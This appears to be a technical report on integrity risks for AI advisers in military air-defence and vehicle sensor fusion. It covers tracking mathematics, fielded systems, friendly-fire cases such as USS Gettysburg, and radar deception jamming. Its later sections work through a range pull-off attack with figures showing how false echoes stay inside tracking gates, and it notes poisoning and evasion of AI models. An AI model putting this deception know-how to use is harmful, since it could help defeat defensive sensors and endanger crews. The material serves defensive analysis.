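# Integrity and Tampering Risks for AI in Air Defence and Vehicle-Mounted Sensor Fusion

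## How sensor readings become advice

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones, establishing which are hostile, and stopping those before they reach their targets. For much of its history, operators combined the information themselves, watching separate displays, listening to the radio and keeping the overall picture on a plotting table or in their heads. Software in air-defence posts and armoured vehicles now does a growing part of that work by combining readings from several sensors into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. Newer designs add an AI adviser, which ranks threats and recommends actions from the fused picture, while a person decides. The picture and the advice are useful only if they have integrity, meaning that nobody has made them false or altered them without authority. An adversary can try to do so at nearly every stage, from the signals that reach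 the sensors to the display the operator reads, so this section describes those stages first.

Sensor readings become advice in seven steps. A sensor registers that something is there (detection) and measures properties such as its distance or direction (measurement). Software works out which known object, if any, the measurements belong to (association) and updates its estimate of where that object is and how it is moving (the track). It then determines what the object is (identification), how urgent it is compared with everything else in the sky (threat ranking), and what the crew might do about it (advice). The statistical methods for association and tracking are decades old. Trained AI models have been added mostly at the two ends of the process, to recognise objects in sensor data and to rank them afterwards.

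This section uses one invented example throughout, with round numbers. Vehicle A has a radar and a camera. Vehicle B, 2 km to its east, has only a camera. The two are connected by a data link, a radio network that units use to share tracks and orders (NATO's main one is Link 16). An AI adviser in vehicle A works from what both vehicles report. A drone is approaching from due north, about 8 km from A.

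### What each sensor measures and misses

A radar transmits a radio pulse and picks up the echo, a weakened, delayed and frequency-shifted copy of the pulse. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) model the received signal this way in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*. The delay gives the range, the frequency (Doppler) shift gives the speed, and the direction of arrival gives the angle. For the drone at 8 km, the delay is about 53 millionths of a second. The speed is only the radial velocity, the part along the line of sight, which radar measures directly according to *CLOCs-R* (2026), a paper on long-range detection for vehicles. A drone flying straight across the beam therefore produces almost no Doppler shift.

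Radar lacks detail. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensors for cars, rates radar high in rain, in fog and at night, but puts its resolution below that of cameras and too low for fine classification. Hills also block radar. When an aircraft disappears behind a ridge and comes out again, nothing in the new echo shows that it is the same aircraft.

A camera has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is good at showing what an object is, and it gives an accurate bearing because each pixel corresponds to a direction, but it is poor at measuring range. *CaR1* (2025), a paper on camera-radar fusion, calls depth from a single camera an ill-posed problem, meaning that the image alone does not determine the distance. For example, a 2 m drone at 1 km and a 20 m aircraft at 10 km cover the same number of pixels. Cameras also perform worse in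 darkness, glare and fog.

Vehicle B's camera partly makes up for this. A's camera shows the drone due north, B's shows it about 14 degrees west of north, and the two lines of sight cross at one point. If each bearing is off by a tenth of a degree, the crossing point gives the drone's range from A to within about 80 m (one standard deviation). This is much less precise than a radar reading, but it doesn't depend on the radar. The method works only if both cameras are pointing at the same drone and each vehicle's own position and heading are correct.

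Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible light, so they work at night, and they emit nothing that would reveal their position. Hensoldt, a German sensor manufacturer, says its infrared system for aircraft detects and locates incoming missiles without transmitting, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Infrared missile warning systems from Hensoldt to equip Helsing autonomous combat aircraft* (2026). As with an ordinary camera, range is hard to judge from a single infrared image.

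Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, since it may be a civilian aircraft without the equipment or a friendly one whose equipment is broken. The data link carries only what other units have measured, along with their errors and some delay. If the drone flies at 50 m/s, a position report that is one second old is off by 50 m unless the receiving software adjusts for the drone's movement.

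No single type of sensor is enough. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* describes a 90-page handbook that a US military task force released in July 2026. The handbook recommends combining radar for range, direction and speed with optical and infrared cameras for confirmation, microphones for motor and propeller noise, and receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals. It also warns that terrain, buildings, foliage and weather distort radar and infrared readings, so two sensors that seem independent may fail together under the same conditions.

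### From readings to a track

*State estimation and tracking* (Barr, Hiscocks and colleagues, 2021), a lesson from the British defence laboratory Dstl and its partners, starts from the problem that a tracker cannot observe an object's true position directly. Every measurement is noisy, some report things that are not there (false alarms), and sometimes a real object produces no measurement (a missed detection). The standard remedy is a loop in which the tracker predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the new reading, corrects the estimate, and repeats. The Kalman filter is the classic version, and it gives an exact answer when motion and measurement are linear and all errors follow the bell curve.

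A single update using range alone shows how the mechanism works. One second ago, the track placed the drone 8,050 m from A and closing at 50 m/s, so the tracker now predicts a range of 8,000 m, with a standard deviation of 30 m. The radar measures 7,960 m, with a standard deviation of 20 m. The residual, which is the sensor's reading minus the tracker's prediction, is therefore −40 m.

How much of that 40 m should the tracker accept? Both numbers are uncertain, and the variance of the residual is the sum of the two variances, as Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out in general form:

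- variance of the prediction: 30² = 900
- variance of the reading: 20² = 400
- variance of the residual: 900 + 400 = 1,300
- gain: 900 / 1,300 = 0.69
- new estimate: 8,000 − 0.69 × 40 ≈ 7,972 m

The gain is the weight given to the reading relative to the prediction. Here the radar is more precise than the prediction, so the estimate moves more than two thirds of the way towards the reading. If the radar were less precise, with a standard deviation of 60 m, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only 8 m.

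The uncertainty shrinks as well. The new variance is (1 − 0.69) × 900, or about 277, so the standard deviation falls from 30 m to roughly 17 m. Barr and colleagues note in passing that this figure does not depend on the reading, which is perhaps the method's most important property for integrity. If the radar had reported 7,910 m, 90 m from the prediction, the estimate would have jumped to about 7,938 m and the filter would still have put its uncertainty at 17 m. The stated confidence reflects how accurate the sensor is supposed to be and includes no check on whether this particular reading was true.

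The check comes earlier, in the gate, which is the region around a track's predicted position within which a new reading is accepted as belonging to that track. The residual's standard deviation is the square root of 1,300, or about 36 m. A common choice is to set the gate at three standard deviations, which here is about 108 m either side of 8,000 m. If the assumed errors are right, 99.7% of genuine range readings fall inside. (In two dimensions, the three-sigma gate is an ellipse that holds about 98.9% of genuine readings.) Barr and colleagues leave the gate's size and shape to the operator because the right choice depends on the scenario.

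The gate widens if the radar misses the drone for a few seconds, because the prediction becomes less certain. If the prediction's standard deviation grows to 60 m, the gate widens to about 190 m and the gain rises to 0.9. After a gap in the data, the track therefore accepts readings from further away and follows them more closely.

Because the gate discards the largest residuals, the ones that remain look smaller than the true errors. For a three-sigma gate, Or's exact formula puts the shrinkage at about 3% of the average squared residual in one dimension and about 5% in two. This is small, but many trackers tune themselves from their own residuals. A tracker that doesn't correct for the shrinkage will overestimate its sensor's accuracy, tighten the gate, and become more likely to reject valid readings. This happens even with perfect models and no adversary.

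So far there has been one drone and one reading. Association, or matching readings to objects, is harder when several readings fall inside one gate or one reading falls inside several. Stone Soup's *Data association - clutter tutorial*, part of an open-source tracking toolkit from Dstl, puts the number of ways to match five objects with ten readings as high as 10¹⁵ if any reading may belong to any number of objects. The simplest shortcut, nearest neighbour, avoids enumerating them by taking the reading closest to the prediction. The tutorial tests it on a simulated object that the sensor detects nine times in ten, with up to nine stray points scattered around it at each step. It warns that with other settings the estimate often drifts off the true path, which tracking specialists call track seduction.

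Better methods include global nearest neighbour, which picks the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch across all tracks, and probabilistic association, which uses every reading in the gate, weighted by the chance that it belongs to the track. Both need more computation, and they reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

A tracking system typically also has a rule for opening a track after a set number of unexplained detections within a set number of looks, such as three out of five, and for dropping it when the uncertainty grows too large or too much time has passed. A persistent stray echo therefore becomes a track, but a single one rarely does. Barr and colleagues list measures for evaluating what the military calls the single integrated air picture, including the share of real objects that have a track, the share of tracks with no real object behind them, and how steadily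 a track keeps its identity. Testers can compute these only if they know where every object really was, which is possible on a test range but seldom in combat.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Vehicle A has two sensors, and its designers must choose at what stage of processing to combine their data. Wei and colleagues define the options by the order of three operations: merging, extracting features (turning raw data into compact numerical descriptions), and producing an output, such as identifying a drone and its location.

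Early fusion combines the sensor data before a model processes them. For example, software projects raw radar points onto the camera image, and a single model works on the result. Middle fusion extracts features from each sensor's data separately, merges the features, and passes them to one output stage. Late fusion runs a complete detection chain for each sensor and merges only the final detections.

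Middle fusion is currently the most common approach in driving research. Late fusion is the easiest to extend, since an engineer can add a sensor without retraining everything else. But *RadarXFormer* (2026) points out that it depends heavily on the quality of each separate detector and discards intermediate information that might have settled a doubtful case. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes much the same trade-off, in which late fusion is modular but alignment between the sensors is weaker.

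These labels don't show how the sensors work together, though. *CLOCs-R* discusses a design called CenterFusion that starts from objects the camera has found and attaches radar returns to them. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, its velocity errors fell sharply and its overall score rose. But mean average precision, which measures how well a system finds objects, improved only marginally, because radar can only refine what the camera has already found. Someone who read "camera and radar" on the brochure would probably assume, wrongly in this case, that either sensor could catch what the other missed.

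There are fewer ways to fuse data between vehicles than within one. Raw radar data and full video are far bulkier than finished tracks, so military data links tend to carry tracks and detections. Data from A and B is therefore combined by late fusion, however A fuses its own sensor data. B can't measure range, so it contributes a bearing and perhaps a label ("fixed-wing drone").

Most published comparisons come from cars, so their performance figures may not apply to air defence, although their definitions do. *CLOCs-R* gives the range of automotive radar as 250 m or more. Air-defence radars work at up to a thousand times that distance, and the objects they track may cover only a few pixels in any camera image.

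### From track to recommendation

A track gives a target's position and velocity, with error bars, but not whether the target is a threat. According to *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), an air-defence system must also classify the target, recognise its intent, assess the threat and allocate weapons. The first two steps use IFF replies, camera labels, speed, height, route and where the track first appeared.

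Ranking can be as simple as sorting by time to arrival. The drone at 7,972 m, closing at 50 m/s, is about 160 seconds away. If a second track appears at 12,000 m, closing at 200 m/s, it is 60 seconds away and goes to the top of the list. If it then gives a valid IFF reply, it is removed from the list. A 40 m error in the drone's range shifts its arrival time by less than a second and doesn't change the order, but an identity error can remove a hostile track from the list or put a friendly one at the top.

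After ranking the threats, the system matches interceptors to them, which is known as the weapon-target assignment problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known efficient method always finds the best answer. Practical systems use good approximations instead, which is one reason designers turn to machine learning for this step.

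Research prototypes of an AI adviser already follow this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains a model by trial and error to decide which drone in a swarm to stop first. The model outputs threat scores or a ranked target list, which a human operator approves or changes. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes a broader adviser. It would combine radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports to estimate how probable and how severe a threat is, and show the operator the chain of evidence behind the estimate. An operator who saw that "hostile" rested on one camera label could then question it. A human would have to approve any action that affects a weapon. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the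 US handbook divides the work similarly, with AI sorting, correlating and flagging while people decide what to engage.

### Systems fielded, ordered and planned

Products that do much of this are on the market, and most public information about them comes from the companies that sell them.

HENSOLDT's *Ceretron* page describes a sensor suite for land vehicles that fuses data streams into an "AI-supported operational picture" for the crew. The company says that fusion significantly lowers the risk of false alarms, that a process that now takes minutes can be done in milliseconds, and that it will develop an assistance system with the potential for "a fully automated chain of action". The page gives no test results for these claims. In May 2025, the company announced more modest progress. The software had reached its first release milestone, at which it controlled optical reconnaissance sensors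 and displayed video and algorithm results in near real time (HENSOLDT, 2025). The company planned to add further sensors and links to battle-management systems, with a new release every six months.

In November 2025 HENSOLDT (2025) reported a contract worth just under one billion euros to equip the German army's new Luchs 2 reconnaissance vehicle, with Ceretron as its central mission system. The first batch covers 274 vehicles, and the contract runs until 2032. According to the company, the software will automatically detect, identify and track objects and people, and prioritise information for the crew. This makes it close to an AI adviser, though not quite one. The announced sensors are thermal and daylight cameras with a laser rangefinder, an all-round camera system, a radio direction finder, a laser warning system and microphones. The list includes no radar, and the rangefinder supplies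 the distance that a camera image lacks. Ceretron can also pass its picture to MDOcore, a larger Hensoldt software suite. *Artificial intelligence tools to be integrated into HENSOLDT MDOcore platform* (Taylor, 2026) describes a plan, agreed in June 2026, to add AI based on language models and computer vision to that suite.

Ground-based air defence is at an earlier stage of adopting AI, at least in Hensoldt's case. The company's widely used TRML-4D radar serves the German-made IRIS-T SLM air-defence system. In *Hensoldt secures EUR100 million order for TRML-4D radars from Diehl Defence*, Rozouvan reports that the radar can track around 1,500 targets at ranges up to 250 km and that Germany had funded at least 16 of them for Ukraine by April 2025. In June 2025, HENSOLDT (2025) named AI-based target detection in the TRML-4D and the fusion of data from many kinds of source as first steps in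 a closer partnership with the missile maker Diehl Defence. These were plans, so the radar's record in Ukraine is not evidence about AI.

Nexus, from the Dutch company Intelic, is closer to the running example. A Reuters story, printed as Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026), describes a test against a mock target at a disused Dutch airbase in late September 2026. Nexus combined data from several manufacturers' radars, sensors and cameras to identify an incoming object as an attack, a reconnaissance drone confirmed by image recognition that it was an enemy drone, and a person decided to launch the interceptor. Intelic's chief executive said that the process could be fully autonomous. The UA.NEWS summary, *AI startup integrates various air defense systems into a single network*, omits the test's location, so it reads rather like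 a trial in Ukraine. Nexus is, however, being rolled out in Ukraine alongside Delta, the country's own battle-management system, according to the Reuters story. In Reuters' *Dutch military invests millions in drone software platform* (July 2026), Intelic dates the software's first battlefield use to 2025. Neither Reuters story reports how well the fusion performs in Ukraine.

The Pentagon wants something similar for missiles and threats in space. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, was seeking software to fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and intelligence reports, Military Times reported. According to the request, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", which is the association problem again. The unit wants alerts with confidence scores, results on screen within five seconds of the data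 arriving and preferably within two, and a design that can work with an analyst approving each step, with a human supervising, or automatically. Bidders should show that their software beats current systems on speed and accuracy. Military Times does not list resistance to false data among the requirements.

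## What integrity means and where it can be lost

A fused picture has lost its integrity when it misleads its crew because an adversary has interfered with it or a component has failed unnoticed. This can happen in combat even if the picture was quick and accurate on a test range. Security engineers use "integrity" in several senses, and the most common one in computing is too narrow for air defence.

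### Why an unaltered message can be false

*NIST Special Publication 1800-25A* (Lusty, Sexton and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes integrity as one of three pillars of information security, along with confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it) and availability (getting it reliably and on time). In the running example, an adversary who only reads the tracks on the data link between vehicles A and B breaches confidentiality. An adversary who jams the link with noise takes away availability, and one who changes a bearing on its way from B to A breaches integrity.

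NIST's glossary entry *integrity* collects more than twenty definitions from official documents. The most common is guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it includes authenticity, the property that a message really comes from the source it names. Authenticity is better kept separate here, because if someone has tampered with B's software, B can send authentic messages that contain altered bearings.

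Neither property guarantees that a message is true. Suppose an adversary transmits a false echo, and A's radar measures the drone's range as 8,600 m when it is really 8,000 m. A's computer adds a cryptographic code to the report and sends it to B. B's computer checks the code and correctly confirms that the message came from A and arrived unchanged, but the reported range is still wrong by 600 m. This attack does not violate NIST's narrower definition of *data integrity*, which covers unauthorised alteration in storage, processing and transit, because the falsehood arose before there was any data to protect. Conversely, a farmer who phones to report a drone may be telling the truth, though the crew cannot authenticate the call.

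A crew therefore needs integrity in a wider sense, meaning that the picture has not become false for any reason. The institute's list includes two definitions that come closer to this. One, from an older US defence standard, covers accidental as well as malicious alteration, so a fault counts. The other, from satellite navigation, defines integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. RNT Foundation's *PNT Terms Definitions* (2025), a navigation glossary, has nearly the same wording. By this standard, a tracker that has lost its radar keeps its integrity if it displays "range uncertain", but not if it goes on displaying an old range as if it were current.

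Accountants were early to face the problem of checking a picture against the world. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model of integrity for business data. One of its rules is that trusted data must be verified as a consistent representation of the real world. *Commercial Security*, a later explanation of the model, gives the example of a stock list, which staff can check by counting the stock. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) presents the reactions of 38 specialists to the model. The workshop's auditing group added that data becomes more doubtful as time passes since the last check, and that missed checks should be reported.

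Data goes out of date much faster in air defence, where the drone in the running example covers 500 m in ten seconds. The crew also cannot count the drones without using more sensors, which an adversary may be deceiving too. Independent sensors therefore replace the stock count as a check on the data, and the check is less reliable if the same deception can affect several of them.

### Five places where falsehood can enter

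The route from the sky to the operator's eyes offers five places to introduce a falsehood. The examples in the table are invented.

| Place | Example | What an attacker needs | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A cheap drone that looks to radar like a larger, more dangerous one | An object in view of the sensors | Different kinds of sensor; checks on how the object behaves |
| Signal | A false echo that puts the drone 600 m too far away | A transmitter or light source that reaches the sensor | Checks within the sensor; the gate; comparison with other sensors |
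| Message | A forged bearing from vehicle B | A way into the radio network, and usually its secret keys | Cryptographic checks on origin and content |
| Model or software | A model that has learned from doctored data to label this drone a bird | Access to training data, updates, a supplier or the computer itself | Control of data and updates; attestation; testing |
| Displayed output | A screen that shows a 20-second-old position as current | Access to the display or its software | Visible data ages and fault warnings; a second display |

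An attacker can tamper with the scene or the signal without access to the defender's system, because sensors take in whatever arrives from outside. Cryptography offers little help. A friendly aircraft can answer a coded IFF question, but a drone's echo carries no cryptographic signature for the radar to check. The defender can instead check whether a reading is physically plausible and whether it agrees with other sensors. A sudden jump to 8,600 m, for example, falls well outside the tracking gate and disagrees with the point where the two cameras' lines of sight cross.

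Messages are easier to protect because the defender controls both ends. They are also worth protecting because a small change can have a large effect. If an attacker changes B's bearing from 14 degrees west of north to 10, the lines of sight cross 11.3 km from A instead of 8 km. The discrepancy is obvious while A's radar is working, but if the attacker is also jamming the radar, the crossing point may be A's only estimate of the target's range.

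A decoy misleads only the crews that see it, and only while it flies. Attacking a model or its software is harder, but every vehicle that installs the doctored model has the same blind spot until someone finds it.

Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, classes both data poisoning and evasion as integrity attacks. Poisoning is a form of tampering in which an attacker manipulates the training data so that the model learns wrong patterns. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and exploits its existing imperfections with an adversarial example, an input designed to make it give a wrong answer. That input can arrive through the scene, the signal or a message. Attestation, a computer's cryptographic proof of which software it is running, would confirm that a vehicle has the approved model, but that model would still give the wrong label.

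Saltini also calls integrity attacks the most prevalent kind of cyber attack, but gives no count, so this is better read as a judgement than a measurement. Her more useful point is that a breach of confidentiality may later compromise a system's integrity even if it alters nothing at the time, because an attacker who learns how a model works can probably find better ways to fool it.

### One wrong range, several causes

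Jamming, deception, decoys, tampering and faults can all spoil what the crew knows about the drone, but they do so differently.

Jamming hides the target's echo in noise, so the radar gives no range or only an occasional one. This is a loss of availability, and an accurate display would show it. Deception gives a working radar a false echo to measure, which produces the 8,600 m reading. With a decoy, the range is right because there is a real object at 8,000 m, but the identification is wrong. With tampering, the radar measures 8,000 m correctly, and altered software then changes the figure to 8,600 m. A fault can produce the same figure without an adversary, since a timing error of 4 millionths of a second in the receiver adds 600 m to every range.

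The deceived radar, the altered software and the faulty receiver look identical on A's screen. The cameras show that the range is wrong, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to check the radar's raw data or its readings of other objects. If the receiver's timing is off, everything the radar detects appears 600 m too far away, including a hill whose distance is on the map. A false echo would more likely affect one target. If software altered the range, the raw data still contains the correct one. These checks need stored data and a few minutes, and a crew may have neither when a drone is 160 seconds away.

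Jamming can also lead to a loss of integrity. It leaves gaps in the data, and after a gap the gate is wider, so a false reading can pull the track away more easily. The crew may also treat missing data as information. An aircraft that does not answer an IFF question may be hostile, may have a broken transponder, or may have answered when the receiver was not working. If the crew takes silence to mean "not a friend", they can misidentify a friendly aircraft.

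### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A US Navy crew made that kind of mistake with no known deceiver involved. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with drones and anti-ship missiles. Early on 22 December, local time, its crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation report, reports that the first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. Both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also singled out a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

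Investigators found problems with several of the systems that should have identified the jets. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. That evening it was down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times, and apparently came back more than two hours before the shots. But a working link can still lack the data needed to identify aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that aircraft on Link 16 automatically send out messages giving their own position and identity, and investigators listed a problem with these messages among the ship's deficiencies.

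The IFF system was worse. Watch crews told investigators that it failed often and intermittently in several ways, including out-of-date information on the display, missing replies, and replies that did not match the tracks shared between ships. In the table's terms, these are losses of integrity in the message, the software and the display. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, restoring it only shortly before the engagement, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. These problems coincided by chance, but together they removed much of the independent evidence that sensor fusion depends on.

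The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", Air Force Times reports. That was a fair description of what the system had established, but people then wrongly identified the jets as cruise missiles. They did so partly because observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the Houthi response to that day's American strikes had come sooner than expected. Investigators also blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

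Some invented numbers show how much that belief matters. Suppose that nine in ten unidentified tracks heading for the carrier are friendly and the rest are missiles. A friendly aircraft fails to answer a working IFF system one time in twenty, and a missile never answers. Silence then raises the probability that a track is hostile from 10% to 69%. If a fault makes half of all friendly aircraft appear silent, the same silence raises it only to 18%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault can reason correctly and still put the probability at 69%. The navigation definition of integrity requires that the operator receive a timely warning of the fault.

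Even so, the faults do not fully explain the shooting. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators as concluding that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile at about the time of the first shot. The correct identity was therefore available somewhere in the network, but the officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes from the first report of the engagement to order a stop. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and watch crew on the cruiser who did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. The cruiser had spent only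 seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group. Over-reliance on equipment contributed to the shooting, but so did the failure of people outside the cruiser to get their better information across.

### Could the crew have told a fault from an attack?

Operators probably can't tell interference from a fault by the symptoms alone. A jammer can cut a data link, and so can a bad connection. A missing IFF reply could be due to a missile, a jammed receiver or a software defect. Old positions on a screen may come from a delay or from someone replaying old messages. The Gettysburg's crew was also under attack at the time, so it was reasonable to suspect interference in any of these cases.

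The history of the failures was more informative, and it points to a fault. The problems had come and gone for weeks, and some had begun before the ship reached the Red Sea on 18 December, when Houthi jamming could hardly have reached it. The Navy's later findings also point to a fault. One official told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another put spending on fixes to the ships' combat software at more than $55 million. A defect shared by many ships is evidence against local jamming, but not by itself against tampering, because a doctored software update would also affect every ship that installed it. Only examining the software can settle whether there was tampering.

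The crew on watch knew little of this history because the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command. Frequent faults can also hide an attack, because on a ship where the link drops out every day, an adversary's first successful interference looks like another routine fault.

In the minutes before firing, though, the crew did not need to know the cause. Whether the problem is a fault or an attack, the crew should stop treating silence as evidence and seek confirmation by voice radio, from another ship or from the flight schedule. The cause matters afterwards, because repairing a receiver will not stop a jammer, and replacing a part may destroy traces of tampering.

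The published evidence supports a fault. The US military's first statement, reprinted by California Insider, ruled out hostile fire, which excludes an enemy missile but not electronic interference. Published accounts of the investigation describe equipment faults, software defects and human error. They report no finding of jamming, deception or tampering, and attribute no part of the decision to AI. There is no positive evidence of an attack on the ship's systems, though a small doubt remains because the Navy redacted many of the investigation report's conclusions.

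### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Less is public about two later incidents, both during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Iranian missile, drone and aircraft attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said Kuwait had acknowledged it. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

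It is less certain who fired. The official phrase could mean a ground battery or a fighter on an air-defence mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a similar account from the Wall Street Journal. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, and Central Command declined to comment.

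The reason for the misidentification is unknown. In March it was not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that switched-off IFF would not have justified firing, because failing to answer does not by itself show hostile intent. No published evidence connects the losses with AI, jamming or tampering.

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet. Iran's armed forces also blamed another American aircraft, specifically an F-16, but the semi-official Mehr news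 agency credited an Iranian air-defence battery, according to Reuters' *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* explains that "incorrect targeting" is the Pentagon's new standard term for what it used to call friendly fire. The term describes the outcome but not the cause, which could be a deceived sensor, a failed data link, a bad recommendation or a pilot's mistake. The full investigation into the downing is still under way, and nothing published so far points to AI or to interference with the aircraft's systems.

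## False radar echoes, shifted tracks and decoys

An adversary who can transmit a convincing echo can make a radar show an object that does not exist, or a real object in the wrong place. The usual device is a repeater, which picks up the radar's pulse, stores it, alters it and sends it back. A slight delay is enough to produce a false range like the 8,600 m reading in the running example. The term for this in the radar literature is deception jamming, although it does not hide objects in noise.

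Repeaters improved in response to advances in radar. According to the 2025 survey by Calatrava and colleagues, radars in the 1970s began to combine many echoes while keeping track of each wave's exact phase, which the repeaters of the time could not reproduce. Digital memories that could store a pulse and replay it almost perfectly arrived in the 1990s. A repeater needs less power than a noise jammer because its signal has to exceed the radar's detection threshold but does not have to drown out the real echo. It can also stay silent much of the time, which makes it harder to notice.

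### False objects and moved ones

Calatrava and colleagues distinguish search deception, which fills the radar's view with objects that do not exist, from tracking deception, which shifts a track the radar already holds.

To deceive a search radar, a repeater sends back several copies of each pulse with different delays, so the radar shows a row of false objects at different ranges. If the repeater also times its copies to the sweep of the radar's beam, the objects appear in different directions. Shifting the frequency of the copies gives the objects an apparent speed. The shift has to stay consistent from pulse to pulse, or the energy spreads across many frequencies and the deception fails. Some repeaters add the faint flicker in frequency that rotating or vibrating parts produce. This complicates identification because the flicker from a spinning propeller is one of the signs that identify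 a drone on radar.

Most of the harm comes later in the processing chain. The tracker's rule for opening tracks removes stray echoes but not false objects designed to persist. An AI adviser that sorts objects by arrival time can then rank a fast false object above a slower real drone. According to the survey, the extra objects can also overload processors, cause significant delays and clutter the display.

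Tracking deception is mostly used for self-protection, with the repeater on board the target. The false signal therefore comes from the target's true direction, so the radar measures the bearing correctly but gets the range or speed wrong. Repeaters can also falsify direction, but this is harder against monopulse radars, which work out the angle from a single pulse instead of comparing several. One method of deceiving monopulse radars needs two carefully matched transmitters.

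### How a track leaves its target

The classic form of tracking deception is range pull-off. *AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on a neural network that recognises radar targets and suppresses jamming, divides it into three phases. At first the repeater's false echo overlaps the real one, and the radar cannot separate them. The repeater then gradually increases the false echo's delay, and the tracker follows this stronger echo away from the target. Finally the repeater switches off, leaving no echo at the tracked position, and the radar has to start searching again.

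In the simplest version the false echo drifts at a steady speed:

false range = true range + drift speed × time since the start

Suppose the drone in the running example is 8,000 m away and closing at 50 m/s when its repeater starts a drift of 50 m per one-second scan. The tracker takes the closing speed from the Doppler shift, which the repeater does not change. The uncertainty of each prediction stays at 30 m, so the gain stays at 0.69. All figures are invented, and those that follow ignore random noise.

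| Second | True range (m) | False range (m) | Residual (m) | Range on the track (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,950 | 8,000 | 50 | 7,985 | 35 |
| 2 | 7,900 | 8,000 | 65 | 7,980 | 80 |
| 3 | 7,850 | 8,000 | 70 | 7,978 | 128 |
| 5 | 7,750 | 8,000 | 72 | 7,978 | 228 |
| 10 | 7,500 | 8,000 | 72 | 7,978 | 478 |

The residual stops growing when each correction, 0.69 times the residual, equals the 50 m of new drift. This happens at about 72 m (50 / 0.69), well inside the 108 m gate. No single reading looks wrong, because 72 m is only two standard deviations from zero and about one genuine reading in twenty is at least that far off.

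After ten seconds the track is wrong by nearly half a kilometre, but the filter still estimates its uncertainty at 17 m. The drift also happens to cancel the drone's approach. For as long as the deception lasts, the screen shows the drone at 7,978 m, apparently 160 seconds away, so an adviser that ranks threats by arrival time does not move it up the list.

The real echo is still there, but by the fourth second it falls 128 m short of the prediction, outside the gate, so the tracker no longer assigns it to the drone's track. If the radar can still detect it, the tracker will probably open a second track for it a few seconds later, on the same bearing as the first. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which track is real, and two drones flying one behind the other would look the same.

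### Testing a run of residuals

Averaging ten residuals makes a pull-off much easier to detect than looking at one. Genuine residuals scatter on both sides of zero and largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 36 m each, the average of ten has a standard error of 36 / √10, or 11.4 m. The first ten residuals of the pull-off average 69 m, which is six standard errors from zero and would almost never happen by chance.

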